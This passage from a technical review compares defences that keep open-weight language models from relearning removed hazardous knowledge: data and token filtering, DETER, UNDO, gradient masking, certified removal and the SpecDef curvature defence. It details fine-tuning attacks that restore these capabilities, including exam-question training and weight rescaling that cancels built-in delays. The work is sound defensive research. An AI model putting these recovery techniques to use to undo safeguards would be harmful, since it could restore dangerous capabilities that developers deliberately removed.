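PATCHER reduces the success rate of attacks by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three tests, compared with the next best method, which in each case was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. All three figures come from attacks with a single training set. On the first test, PATCHER lowered the success rate from 56.0% to 18.2%, but when the attacker trained on a different dataset, it lowered the rate on the same test only from 76.1% to 71.4%. These main results are for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Like the experiments by Zloczower and colleagues, they measure compliance with harmful requests, so they provide no evidence that PATCHER can remove knowledge.

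In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues introduced gradient sealing, a defence against teaching a model forbidden facts. They tested it with WMDP attacks more than twice as long as TAR withstood in the comparison of nine defences. In their experiments with invented authors, however, they attacked the defended model at the same learning rate as the undefended one. Doing this with NPO-SAM would have overstated its resistance. The unprotected Llama learned fastest at the highest of the five rates, and NPO-SAM lasted 63 steps at that rate but only 43 at a lower one.

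## How much fine-tuning do removals made during training withstand?

A developer who acts before or during pretraining can keep the chatbot from learning medicine. Fine-tuning then has to teach the subject rather than uncover existing knowledge, so these models should withstand more fine-tuning than models modified after training. They usually do, but results for a single filtered model range from about 126 fine-tuning steps to more than 10,000, and even 10,000 steps are a tiny fraction of the original training.

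### The filter behind Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter to check a very large collection of documents with little compute. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a plain text search then looked for those terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection, went into the training data without further checks. In the complete version of the filter, a small classifier examined the rest and rejected only those that looked hazardous. Running this classifier took 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

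The strict version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms. This also removes some harmless biology documents, which O'Brien and colleagues accepted because they worried more about missing hazardous ones. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

In the heaviest attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model in four runs of 10,000 steps on scientific text about the subjects that the filter had removed. Two runs changed all the weights, and two trained only a small set of added weights. The filtered models resisted this attack far longer than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of hazardous text.

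Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is a less demanding attack, and it gives better evidence about what the filtered models had learned. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. If those models had contained much hidden knowledge, some of it would probably have resurfaced, as it did in the TAR model after training on harmless text.

One attack adjusted the filtered models' internal representations, without changing their weights, until they answered 32 practice questions correctly. It was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but the models did no better when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice exams. Any attack that trains a model on exam questions might do the same.

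### Ten thousand steps or 126

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also tested the strictly filtered model in the experiment where TAR withstood 66 steps. The model scored 40.8% on WMDP-bio before fine-tuning and passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate, averaged over three runs. At a third of that rate, it reached only 47.6% by the end of the run, at 510 steps. Filtering withstood about twice as many steps as the best of the other nine defences, but only about 1/80 of the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues report.

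| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati, Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's data | 305 million tokens of scientific text, counting both passes | 1,020 WMDP-bio questions |
| Amount per step | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Test | WMDP-bio without the easily guessed questions, and a version without answer options | 255 other WMDP-bio questions |
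| End of the attack | After two passes through the text | Above 60%, or after 510 steps |

The learning rate probably isn't the main reason for the difference. O'Brien and colleagues chose a rate between the two used in the shorter experiment, and their attack still failed after many more steps.

The data seem to matter more. At six questions per step, 126 steps cover 756 questions, so the model passed the threshold before it had seen all 1,020 training questions. If a question averages 100 tokens, the attacker used about 76,000 tokens, roughly 1/4,000 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used.

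Training on 756 questions seems unlikely to teach a model enough biology to answer hundreds of unrelated ones. But the test questions came from the same exam, and Deeb and Roger had found many near-duplicates in WMDP, so some test questions may closely resemble the training questions. The model may also have learned habits such as choosing the longest answer, which should work better on ordinary WMDP-bio questions than on the reduced set that O'Brien and colleagues used.

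The two experiments also set different standards for the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on WMDP-bio. An attacker who reaches 60% has therefore done more than restore what the filter removed, so getting there in 126 steps looks even more like a failure of the defence. The higher score could also mean that the attack taught the model more about taking the exam than about biology.

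Fine-tuning the unfiltered version of the same model in the same way would help to separate these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include this test. Its undefended model, which took 10 steps, is Llama 3.1, a different model with different training data. If the unfiltered version of O'Brien and colleagues' model also took 100 steps, filtering would have added almost no resistance to fine-tuning. The result may also depend on the set-up, since the filtered model reached only 45.3% on unseen questions after 293 steps in the October 2026 re-test.

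It is doubtful that a score of 60% means the capability is back, so 126 steps of fine-tuning may not be enough to restore it. The experiment shows that an attacker with several hundred exam questions can quickly raise the filtered model's exam score. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who has to teach the model biology from scientific papers.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to restore the missing knowledge if they can supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, and anyone else should be able to after reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when the relevant passage was in the prompt.

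Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model probably adds little in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could read the text directly. This argument is convincing for isolated facts, but less so for tasks where the hard part is combining many sources.

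### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Removing whole documents from the training data is a crude way to remove a subject. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English web pages it was trained on. A document filter has to either keep such fragments or discard the harmless text around them.

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering individual tokens. In loss masking, the model reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it either.

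The 7,000-fold slowdown mentioned earlier compares pretraining runs and involves no attacker. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford took a filtered model's medical loss $L$ and estimated, from a series of unfiltered models of increasing size, the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute used to train the filtered model. For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000 with removal and about 30 with document filtering.

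The gaps were much smaller in the fine-tuning experiment. Undoing removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and document filtering 1.5 times as many. Removal therefore took about 9 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, although its slowdown was more than 200 times as large. How little a model knows at release is a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning it needs to catch up.

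The trend with model size is also less reassuring than the headline figure. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to recover the capability, whether filtering or RMU had removed it. The share fell faster for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A developer might go beyond filtering, which only withholds information, and teach the model falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues did this by adding altered biology documents to the last phase of training. The models seemed to learn the hazardous material slightly more slowly during attacks, but their test scores before any attack often went up. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

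DETER, the method of Glarou and Jaggi, uses real medical documents but reverses the direction of learning. It first filters out the most medical documents until they account for 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step on documents from the most medical 5%. In simplified form, this step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

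Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\eta$ the current learning rate and $c$ the strength of the suppression. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}$ points in the direction that increases the loss on medical text fastest, and ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until its loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. The last column divides the DETER figure by the approximate number of pretraining tokens, 20 per weight.

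| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 0.010% |

For the largest model, restoring the capability took twenty times as many tokens after DETER as after document filtering, but only nine times as many as after token filtering. The number of tokens needed after DETER grew fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, which Glarou and Jaggi present as favourable scaling. However, the pretraining text grew ninefold over the same range, so the tokens needed as a share of that text show no upward trend. If this continued, a larger model would take more tokens to restore but would come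 proportionally no closer to the number needed to learn from scratch. Four sizes, with one pretraining run each, are not enough to establish a trend, and Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest model than for the others.

Token filtering took about 9 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but only about twice as many in Glarou and Jaggi's. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter document filter. It removed 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. With the kind of threshold Rathi and Radford chose, the same classifier would have missed 15% of the medical documents. The advantage of token filtering over document filtering therefore seems to depend on how much harmless text a developer is willing to discard.

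### Timing and the choice of test

Suppression works much better during pretraining than afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi applied the same reversed learning, with the same medical documents, to a finished filtered model with 521 million weights. Restoring the model's medical ability took 1.06 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER. They don't know whether DETER leaves less medical knowledge in the model or arranges the model's knowledge in a way that makes medicine harder to learn.

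Another experiment with DETER shows that a model's performance at release can be a misleading guide to how hard a capability is to restore. The software that adjusts the weights keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared their averages, a model with 224 million weights had a medical loss 25.2 above that of the unfiltered model, compared with 8.1 when they were separate. Yet the model with the higher loss was easier to restore. It needed 2.5 times as many tokens as a model made with filtering alone, while the model with separate averages needed 3.4 times as many. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack.

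DETER's advantage also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. After the prolonged attack, the largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. The ninefold advantage over token filtering therefore applies to predicting medical papers and may not last for answering medical questions.

### Rebuilding a model by distillation

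A developer who has already trained a chatbot on medicine can't filter the data without starting again, but can use distillation instead. The developer first makes the chatbot stop giving medical answers, using ordinary unlearning, and then trains a second model to copy its outputs. The second model doesn't use the first one's weights, so it can inherit little knowledge that the outputs don't reveal. This is why the copy in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment learned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

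Training the copy from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which starts from a damaged version of the unlearned model instead. UNDO mixes random noise into the unlearned model's weights, then trains the damaged model to match the undamaged version's outputs. Remnants of the old knowledge can survive if little noise is added. More noise destroys more of these remnants, but it also destroys more of the model's general ability, which then takes more compute to rebuild.

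On small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the robustness of a model retrained with perfect data filtering and used 60 to 80% of the compute. This saves compute only if the developer already has a trained model. A new model would need the original pretraining and then most of another run, while O'Brien and colleagues' classifier added less than 1% to training compute. If the developer was going to distil the model anyway, for instance to make a smaller version, unlearning first would add little compute.

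UNDO needs labels for only a small sample of the unwanted material, whereas a filter must judge every document. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues' experiments used models of at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps. Those tests don't establish that UNDO would still match a filtered model after 10,000 steps or in a much larger chatbot.

### Keeping a subject in removable weights

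Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), lets the model learn the unwanted subject but is meant to control where that knowledge is stored. The developer reserves some of the weights for medicine, and only those weights change when the model trains on a text labeled as medical. After pretraining, the developer deletes the reserved weights, which ideally removes the medical knowledge and leaves everything else in place.

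The main attraction of selective gradient masking is that it tolerates labelling errors. If a filter misses a medical document, the model learns from it like any other text. With masking, the reserved weights already handle medicine, so they may absorb much of what the model learns from a missed document. Glarou and Jaggi report that the method can outperform filtering when labels are imperfect, and they describe it as robust to fine-tuning.

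In Shilov and colleagues' own tests, restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps after selective gradient masking as after RMU. This is a clear improvement, but RMU is a low standard. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues left selective gradient masking out of their comparison because no trained model was publicly available, so their results provide no independent check.

### Recovery cost as a share of pretraining

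The next table compares the amount of text used in each attack with the amount used for pretraining. Because fine-tuning and pretraining involve the same number of weights, each attack's share of pretraining tokens is also roughly its share of pretraining compute. The figure for the 126-step attack again assumes 100 tokens per question.

| Model and attack | Threshold | Attacker's tokens | Share of pretraining |
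|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, PubMed papers | Unfiltered model's loss | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Document filtering and RMU, PubMed papers | Unfiltered model's loss | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Token filtering, PubMed papers | Unfiltered model's loss | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| DETER, PubMed papers | Unfiltered model's loss | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| Deep Ignorance, exam questions | 60% on WMDP-bio | About 0.08 million | 0.00001% |
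| Deep Ignorance, scientific text | None fixed; the model resisted throughout | 305 million | 0.055% |

The first four rows come from Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, and the last two from the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues. In the last row, the attacker used 0.055% and failed, so that attack needs more than this to succeed. The figure isn't a lower limit on the model's recovery cost, because the attack with exam questions reached its own threshold on the same model with far less.

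Undoing DETER took far less text than pretraining, even if we count only the medical text. That may be the fairer comparison, since most of the pretraining text has nothing to do with the removed subject. The most medical 5% of the original training text for Glarou and Jaggi's largest model comes to about one billion tokens, and undoing DETER took about 0.2% of that amount.

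## Does proof that the information is gone prove that the capability is hard to restore?

Every recovery cost reported so far comes from attacks that somebody tried, so a better attack could lower it. A developer who could prove that a chatbot contains no medical information would not need to search for a better attack if the proof also implied a high recovery cost. Privacy researchers already have proofs that a model no longer depends on certain data, but such a proof may not imply anything about recovery cost.

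### Certified data removal

Suppose a patient asks a hospital to delete her records after the hospital has trained a model on them. Retraining the model without the records would satisfy her but may be expensive. In certified data removal, the hospital adjusts the existing weights instead and proves that the outcome is statistically close to retraining. Training is partly random, so the comparison is between probabilities. Let $U$ be the weights after the adjustment and $R$ the weights that retraining without the records would have produced. For every set $S$ of possible weights, the guarantee requires

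$$P(U \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in S) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P(R \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in S) + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely an outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, nobody can tell from the weights which procedure produced them.

Researchers first proved this guarantee for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. These classifiers' training loss has a single lowest point, so a developer can estimate how far that point moves when one record is removed and shift the weights accordingly. Random noise in the training hides the small remaining error. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) covers data with a great many features, but it still assumes a generalised linear model, a simple family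 of models that includes linear classifiers. The loss of a language model has no single lowest point, so the same calculation doesn't apply to language models.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) describes another obstacle, which applies to methods that always take the same number of steps and give the guarantee for any starting weights. Such a method could turn random weights into a model almost as good as a retrained one. It therefore can't take many fewer steps than training a model that good from scratch, so the developer might as well retrain. The paper calls this a tension rather than a strict impossibility, because a slightly less reliable model might take far fewer steps to train.

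Perfect data filtering meets this guarantee by definition, but the guarantee covers only the removed documents. A developer could certify that it had removed one medical textbook from a chatbot trained on a hundred others, and the chatbot would have as much medical knowledge as before.

If the developer certified the removal of every medical text, the guarantee would be worth more. It holds for every set of weights, including the set from which a given attack succeeds, so

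$$P(\text{attack on } U \text{ succeeds}) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\text{attack on } R \text{ succeeds}) + \delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and some attack teaches medicine to a never-exposed chatbot within 1,000 steps half the time. Against the certified chatbot, the same attack succeeds between 44% and 56% of the time. The developer would have proved, as no experiment can, that the chatbot approximately meets the never-exposed baseline even against untried attacks. But the inequality only limits how much the two chatbots can differ in their resistance to attack, and the never-exposed chatbot may be easy to retrain.

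### No information, one step

Rosati and colleagues asked whether a proof that the information is gone could ever quantify how hard the capability is to restore. Like Deeb and Roger, they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Two kinds of information could be gone. The first is the information that a model's weights carry about the particular harmful dataset a developer collected. Complete filtering makes this zero, as does certified removal of the whole dataset with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero. The second is the information that a model's representation of a question carries about the correct answer. If this is zero, no method of predicting the answer from the representation can do better than guessing from how often each answer is correct. That is a much stronger condition than the failure of one linear probe.

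Their smallest counterexample is a model with a single weight, $a$. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer $Y$ is the same as $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 for every input and its output carries no information about the answer. An attacker then trains it to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(aX - Y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

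At $a = 0$, the slope of this loss is $-1$. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size, so with a step size of 1 the new weight is $0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1$. The model now outputs $X$, which is always correct.

The model can also have a useful skill. Rosati and colleagues store this skill in a separate weight and train only that weight, on harmless data. The released model was therefore never trained on the harmful dataset, so its weights contain no information about that dataset either. A certificate calculated from either amount of information would have to hold for this model, so it could guarantee no more than one step.

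The example is a weaker objection to a relative definition of removal. From any starting value of $a$, the same step leads to $a - (a - 1) = 1$, so a model with a random weight also learns the task in one step. The released model therefore meets the random-start baseline, and the capability was never hard to learn. The example shows that a capability can be easy to restore even when no information about it remains, but it doesn't show that an attacker gains anything from the release.

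Rosati and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a real release on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They trained a small classifier on top of it to sort news articles into four categories. They set one block of the classifier's weights to zero, so the representation after that block was zero for every article. When they retrained only that block, the model typically reached 70% accuracy after a single step. After 500 steps, it sorted 85% of new articles correctly.

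However, the proof of zero information covers only the representation after the blocked weights. The layers before them were unchanged, and the classifier's first layer had already learned to pick out what matters for sorting news. A tester who looked there would probably have found the information. Blocking the weights only suppressed the capability, and the experiment mainly shows that a proof about one layer can be correct but irrelevant to an attacker.

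Information can also survive in full without helping the attacker much. Rosati and colleagues describe another one-weight model, which starts at 0 and trains on a single harmful example whose answer is $+1$ or $-1$, followed by harmless examples whose answer is always 0. With a step size of 0.1 (the numbers here are illustrative), the harmful example moves the weight to $0.1$ or $-0.1$, and each harmless one shrinks it by a tenth. After 50 harmless examples the weight is only about 0.0005 from zero, but its sign still reveals the answer. An attacker who trains on the harmful example with the same step size needs 19 steps to bring the loss below 0.01, the same number as when starting from a weight of exactly zero, which carries no information.

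In larger models, the order of training seems to matter more. Rosati and colleagues trained Pythia-160M in a long run on general text, inserted a fixed amount of news training at different points, and measured how quickly the model relearned to sort news. Relearning tended to take less time when the news came later, and the time dropped sharply when it came near the end of the run. They didn't measure the information in these models, so only the one-weight calculation shows that recovery time can change while information stays exactly the same.

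### Why equivalent models can learn at different speeds

A reparameterisation leaves every output the same, so it can't add or remove information about the correct answers. It can still make the model learn faster. Suppose that a model's output depends on two weights, $q$ and $k$, only through their product. The pairs $q = 1, k = 1$ and $q = 8, k = 1/8$ both have a product of 1, so the two models behave identically. But the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, and a small training step therefore changes the product by

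$$\Delta(qk) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{L}'(qk)\,(q^2 + k^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. The last bracket is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second, so the same training step moves the second model about 32 times as far.

Language models contain many such products. Attention layers, for example, multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys to determine how much each token draws on the others. Anyone with the weights can multiply all the query weights by 8 and divide all the key weights by 8 without changing what the model does. This takes a single pass over those weights, with no data or training.

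A certificate based on information has to give all these versions the same number of steps, because they contain the same information. Since it must be true of each version, it must be true of the one that learns fastest:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \;\le\; \inf_{g}\, \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g(\theta); A)$$

As before, $B$ is the rule that turns a property of the model into a number of steps, and $\tau^{\epsilon}$ is the recovery time under attack $A$. The property $\gamma(\theta)$ is now the amount of information, and each $T_g(\theta)$ is an equivalent version of the weights. Rescaling cut the recovery time of the scrubbed BERT-tiny from 280 steps to 25, so no information-based certificate for that attack can exceed 25 steps, even for the version that took 280.

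This ceiling would still allow a useful certificate if every model without medical information took at least a million steps to retrain, because the certificate could then guarantee a million steps. But the model in the one-weight example has no information and recovers in one step, so the certificate can guarantee only one.

For plain gradient descent, rescaling the queries and keys has exactly the same effect as changing their learning rates. A factor of 8 is equivalent to training the keys at 64 times the usual rate and the queries at 1/64 of it. In the Pythia experiment, Rosati and colleagues shrank a frozen part of the classifier to 1/50 of its size without changing any output, and the median recovery time rose from 1 step to 306. An attacker could cancel the whole delay by raising the learning rate 2,500-fold.

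Other training algorithms need their own analysis. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately, so a change of scale affects it differently. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents an unlearning method designed to slow relearning under gradient descent, but when the researchers retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion with Adam, the method was about as vulnerable as existing ones.

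### The re-test of Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues applied the same rescaling to the models of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered versions had withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on scientific text. They compared the strictly filtered model with the unfiltered one. Each run used plain gradient descent at one learning rate and trained for 293 steps, going once through 1,172 of the 1,273 WMDP-bio questions, four at a time. They kept 100 other questions for testing and repeated every run three times with the training questions in a different order. In the table, the scale factor is what they multiplied the query weights by before the attack.

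| Model | Scale factor | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final score on training questions | Final score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues describe the earlier results on tamper resistance as "simply artifacts of the parameterization" and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance. The rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, with 69.3% against 68.9%. After rescaling, the unfiltered model was also slower to reach 60% than the original filtered model.

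On unseen questions, which test biology better than questions the model was just trained on, the filtered model still scored six points lower. But the test had only 100 questions, so filtering might make no difference here, or a larger difference than six points. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about five points, although the gap is somewhat more certain than that suggests because both models answered the same questions. Scores also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points for the rescaled filtered model.

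The comparison also favours the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues gave it a scale factor that sped it up, but they tried the unfiltered model only in its original form and with a factor that slowed it down. By their own argument about ceilings, they should have compared the fastest version of each model. Rescaling is equivalent to choosing different learning rates, so the re-test was in effect a very small learning-rate search in which only the filtered model got a better setting. A factor of 8 might have sped up the unfiltered model too, which would have widened the gap.

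The slowed unfiltered model is weak evidence for another reason. O'Brien and colleagues reported that the unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the whole of WMDP-bio at release. If the 100 test questions are typical, the slowed version did about ten points worse on unseen questions after the attack than the original model did at release. An attacker who wants the biology knowledge in that model already has it and has no reason to fine-tune the model this way. Filtering is supposed to make a missing capability hard to restore, and slow training on a model that still has the capability doesn't demonstrate that.

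One result does count heavily against filtering, though it might reflect better exam technique. After 293 fine-tuning steps and fewer than 1,200 questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% on average, which passes the recovery threshold if that threshold is the unfiltered model's score at release, 52.8%. At release, the filtered model got 49.1% of the 405 easily guessed questions right and 34.7% of the rest. If fine-tuning taught it to answer all 405 correctly but taught it no biology, its overall score would rise to about 55%, slightly more than it reached in the re-test.

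O'Brien and colleagues had partly checked for this. They trained the unfiltered model and a less strictly filtered one on about 36 million tokens of general multiple-choice questions, and both gained about two points on the WMDP-bio questions that can't easily be guessed. Lack of exam practice therefore did not fully explain the filtered model's low score. But practice on general questions may not teach the habits that help on WMDP-bio in particular. The re-test used WMDP-bio itself for training and counted the easily guessed questions in the score.

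The re-test also didn't repeat the attack that the filtered models had withstood. A fairer trial would fine-tune both models on scientific papers, try several scale factors and learning rates for each, and score them on questions without shortcuts. The paper appeared in October 2026, and O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have replied yet. The re-test is good evidence that the filtered model is easier to train than it seemed in its released form, but it is far from showing that filtering is useless. With both models in their original form, the filtered one still ended almost 15 points lower on unseen questions.

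### Judging removal by the speed of relearning

Researchers sometimes reason in the opposite direction and take fast relearning as proof that information remained. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which several edits each stopped a model from producing a secret it had memorised. When the researchers trained the edited model on the secret, the secret came back after one to three training steps, depending on the edit. The paper says that a secret that returns in one step "was not removed".

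That conclusion is probably right in this case, because a probe could still read the secret from the edited model without error. But it doesn't follow from the speed of recovery alone, because the one-weight model recovers just as fast even though none of the secret is left in it.

In the same experiment, one attack failed although the information was present. The researchers trained the edited model for 50 steps on related text that didn't mention the secret. The probability it gave to the secret never rose above 0.0026, below their recovery threshold of 0.90. An attacker who didn't already know the secret would not have recovered it through this training, and a tester who ran only this attack would have wrongly concluded that the edit had worked.

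Real removal can make a large difference to an attacker who lacks the removed data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) applied many unlearning methods to image classifiers, which reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining images raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained without the forgotten images stayed at 50% under the same attack. The distance between an unlearned model's weights and the original weights partly predicted how well the model would resist. But a large distance doesn't by itself prove resistance, because a reparameterisation can move the weights a long way without changing any output.

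Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack, by raising the attacker's starting loss or by changing how the model responds to training. They object to treating proof of removal as proof that an attack will be slower. To guarantee a minimum number of training steps, a developer also has to prove a limit on how much progress the attacker can make in each step.

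## Can a minimum cost of attack be proved?

A limit on the attacker's progress per step would imply a minimum attack cost. If the chatbot's loss on medical text has to fall by 1 before its medical knowledge counts as restored, and no step can lower it by more than 0.001, every attack takes at least 1,000 steps. Such a limit is hard to prove because it has to hold even for attacks nobody has tried. Researchers have proved several theorems about the speed of attacks, but most of them give a maximum time for an attacker to finish, while a certificate needs a minimum.

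### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

Rosati and colleagues prove a theorem of the first kind in their paper on information removal. Suppose that every step of gradient descent removes at least a fraction $r$ of the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest achievable value. Reducing the excess from $\Delta_0$ to $\delta$ then takes at most

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{\log(\Delta_0/\delta)}{-\log(1-r)} \right\rceil$$

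steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. If $r$ is 0.1, a hundredfold reduction takes at most 44 steps. The attacker might still finish in five, since some steps could remove much more than a tenth. This is an upper bound on attack time. A developer can use it to show that a release is weak, but never that it is strong.

If no step could remove more than a tenth of the excess, the attacker would need at least 44 steps by the same arithmetic. A certificate requires this kind of lower bound. Rosati and colleagues point out that measuring the released model is not enough to prove one, because the model's response to training changes once training begins.

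### How curvature limits the learning rate

The most developed attempt at a provable defence is SpecDef, from the February 2026 paper by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues. It relies on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Gradient descent measures the slope at one point and takes a step as if the slope stayed the same. Where curvature is high, the slope soon reverses, so a long step overshoots the low point and can end at a higher loss than it started from. If this keeps happening, the loss grows without limit and the model collapses.

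Take a model with two weights and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000\,x^2 + y^2)$$

The curvature is 10,000 along $x$ and 1 along $y$. With a learning rate above 0.0002, each step overshoots the minimum along $x$ by more than the last. Below that rate, each step shrinks $y$ by less than 0.02%, so cutting $y$ to a tenth of its starting value takes more than 11,500 steps. The high curvature along $x$ therefore slows learning along $y$. This lower bound on the number of steps holds for gradient descent with a single fixed learning rate.

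SpecDef deliberately creates very curved directions. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. In most of their experiments, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues chose five layers at random, multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each by a large number $\alpha$, and inserted an extra layer that cancelled the added stretch. This raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. On GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, modifying ten layers took less than 15 seconds.

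Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss:

$$\sigma_1(\nabla^2\mathcal{L}) \;\ge\; \sigma(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma(C)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$$

Here $B$ is a weight matrix the developer can modify, and $\sigma_1(B)$ is its largest singular value. $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network, and the cosines measure how well the three matrices line up. If neither cosine is zero, the developer can make the right-hand side as large as they like by increasing $\sigma_1(B)$.

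### From curvature to steps

High curvature is not yet a high attack cost. To connect the two, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use standard results about gradient descent. One concerns the number of steps $k$ that brings the slope of the loss down to $\epsilon$:

$$k \ge \frac{(L D)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

$L$ is an upper limit on the curvature, and $D$ is the distance from the released weights to a point where the slope is zero. The paper calls the formula a lower bound on the number of steps, but the proof shows only that this many steps are enough. For example, suppose a model has one weight, $a$, which starts at 0, and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}c(a-1)^2$. Then $L = c$ and $D = 1$. With $c = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives a million steps, but gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/c$ reaches the minimum in one step.

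The paper's second result, for a faster method due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, also gives how many steps are enough. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues add that no method using only slopes can improve on Nesterov's rate. This is a lower bound, but it applies to the hardest loss function with a given $L$, and a particular chatbot's loss may be much easier to minimize. The theorems therefore prove that SpecDef raises curvature, but not that an attack needs a minimum number of steps.

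A short calculation shows what is missing. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. Suppose the learning rate is at most $1/L$ and the gradient is never longer than $G$. If the nearest weights with restored medical knowledge are a distance $R$ away, the attack takes at least

$$k \ge \frac{L R}{G}$$

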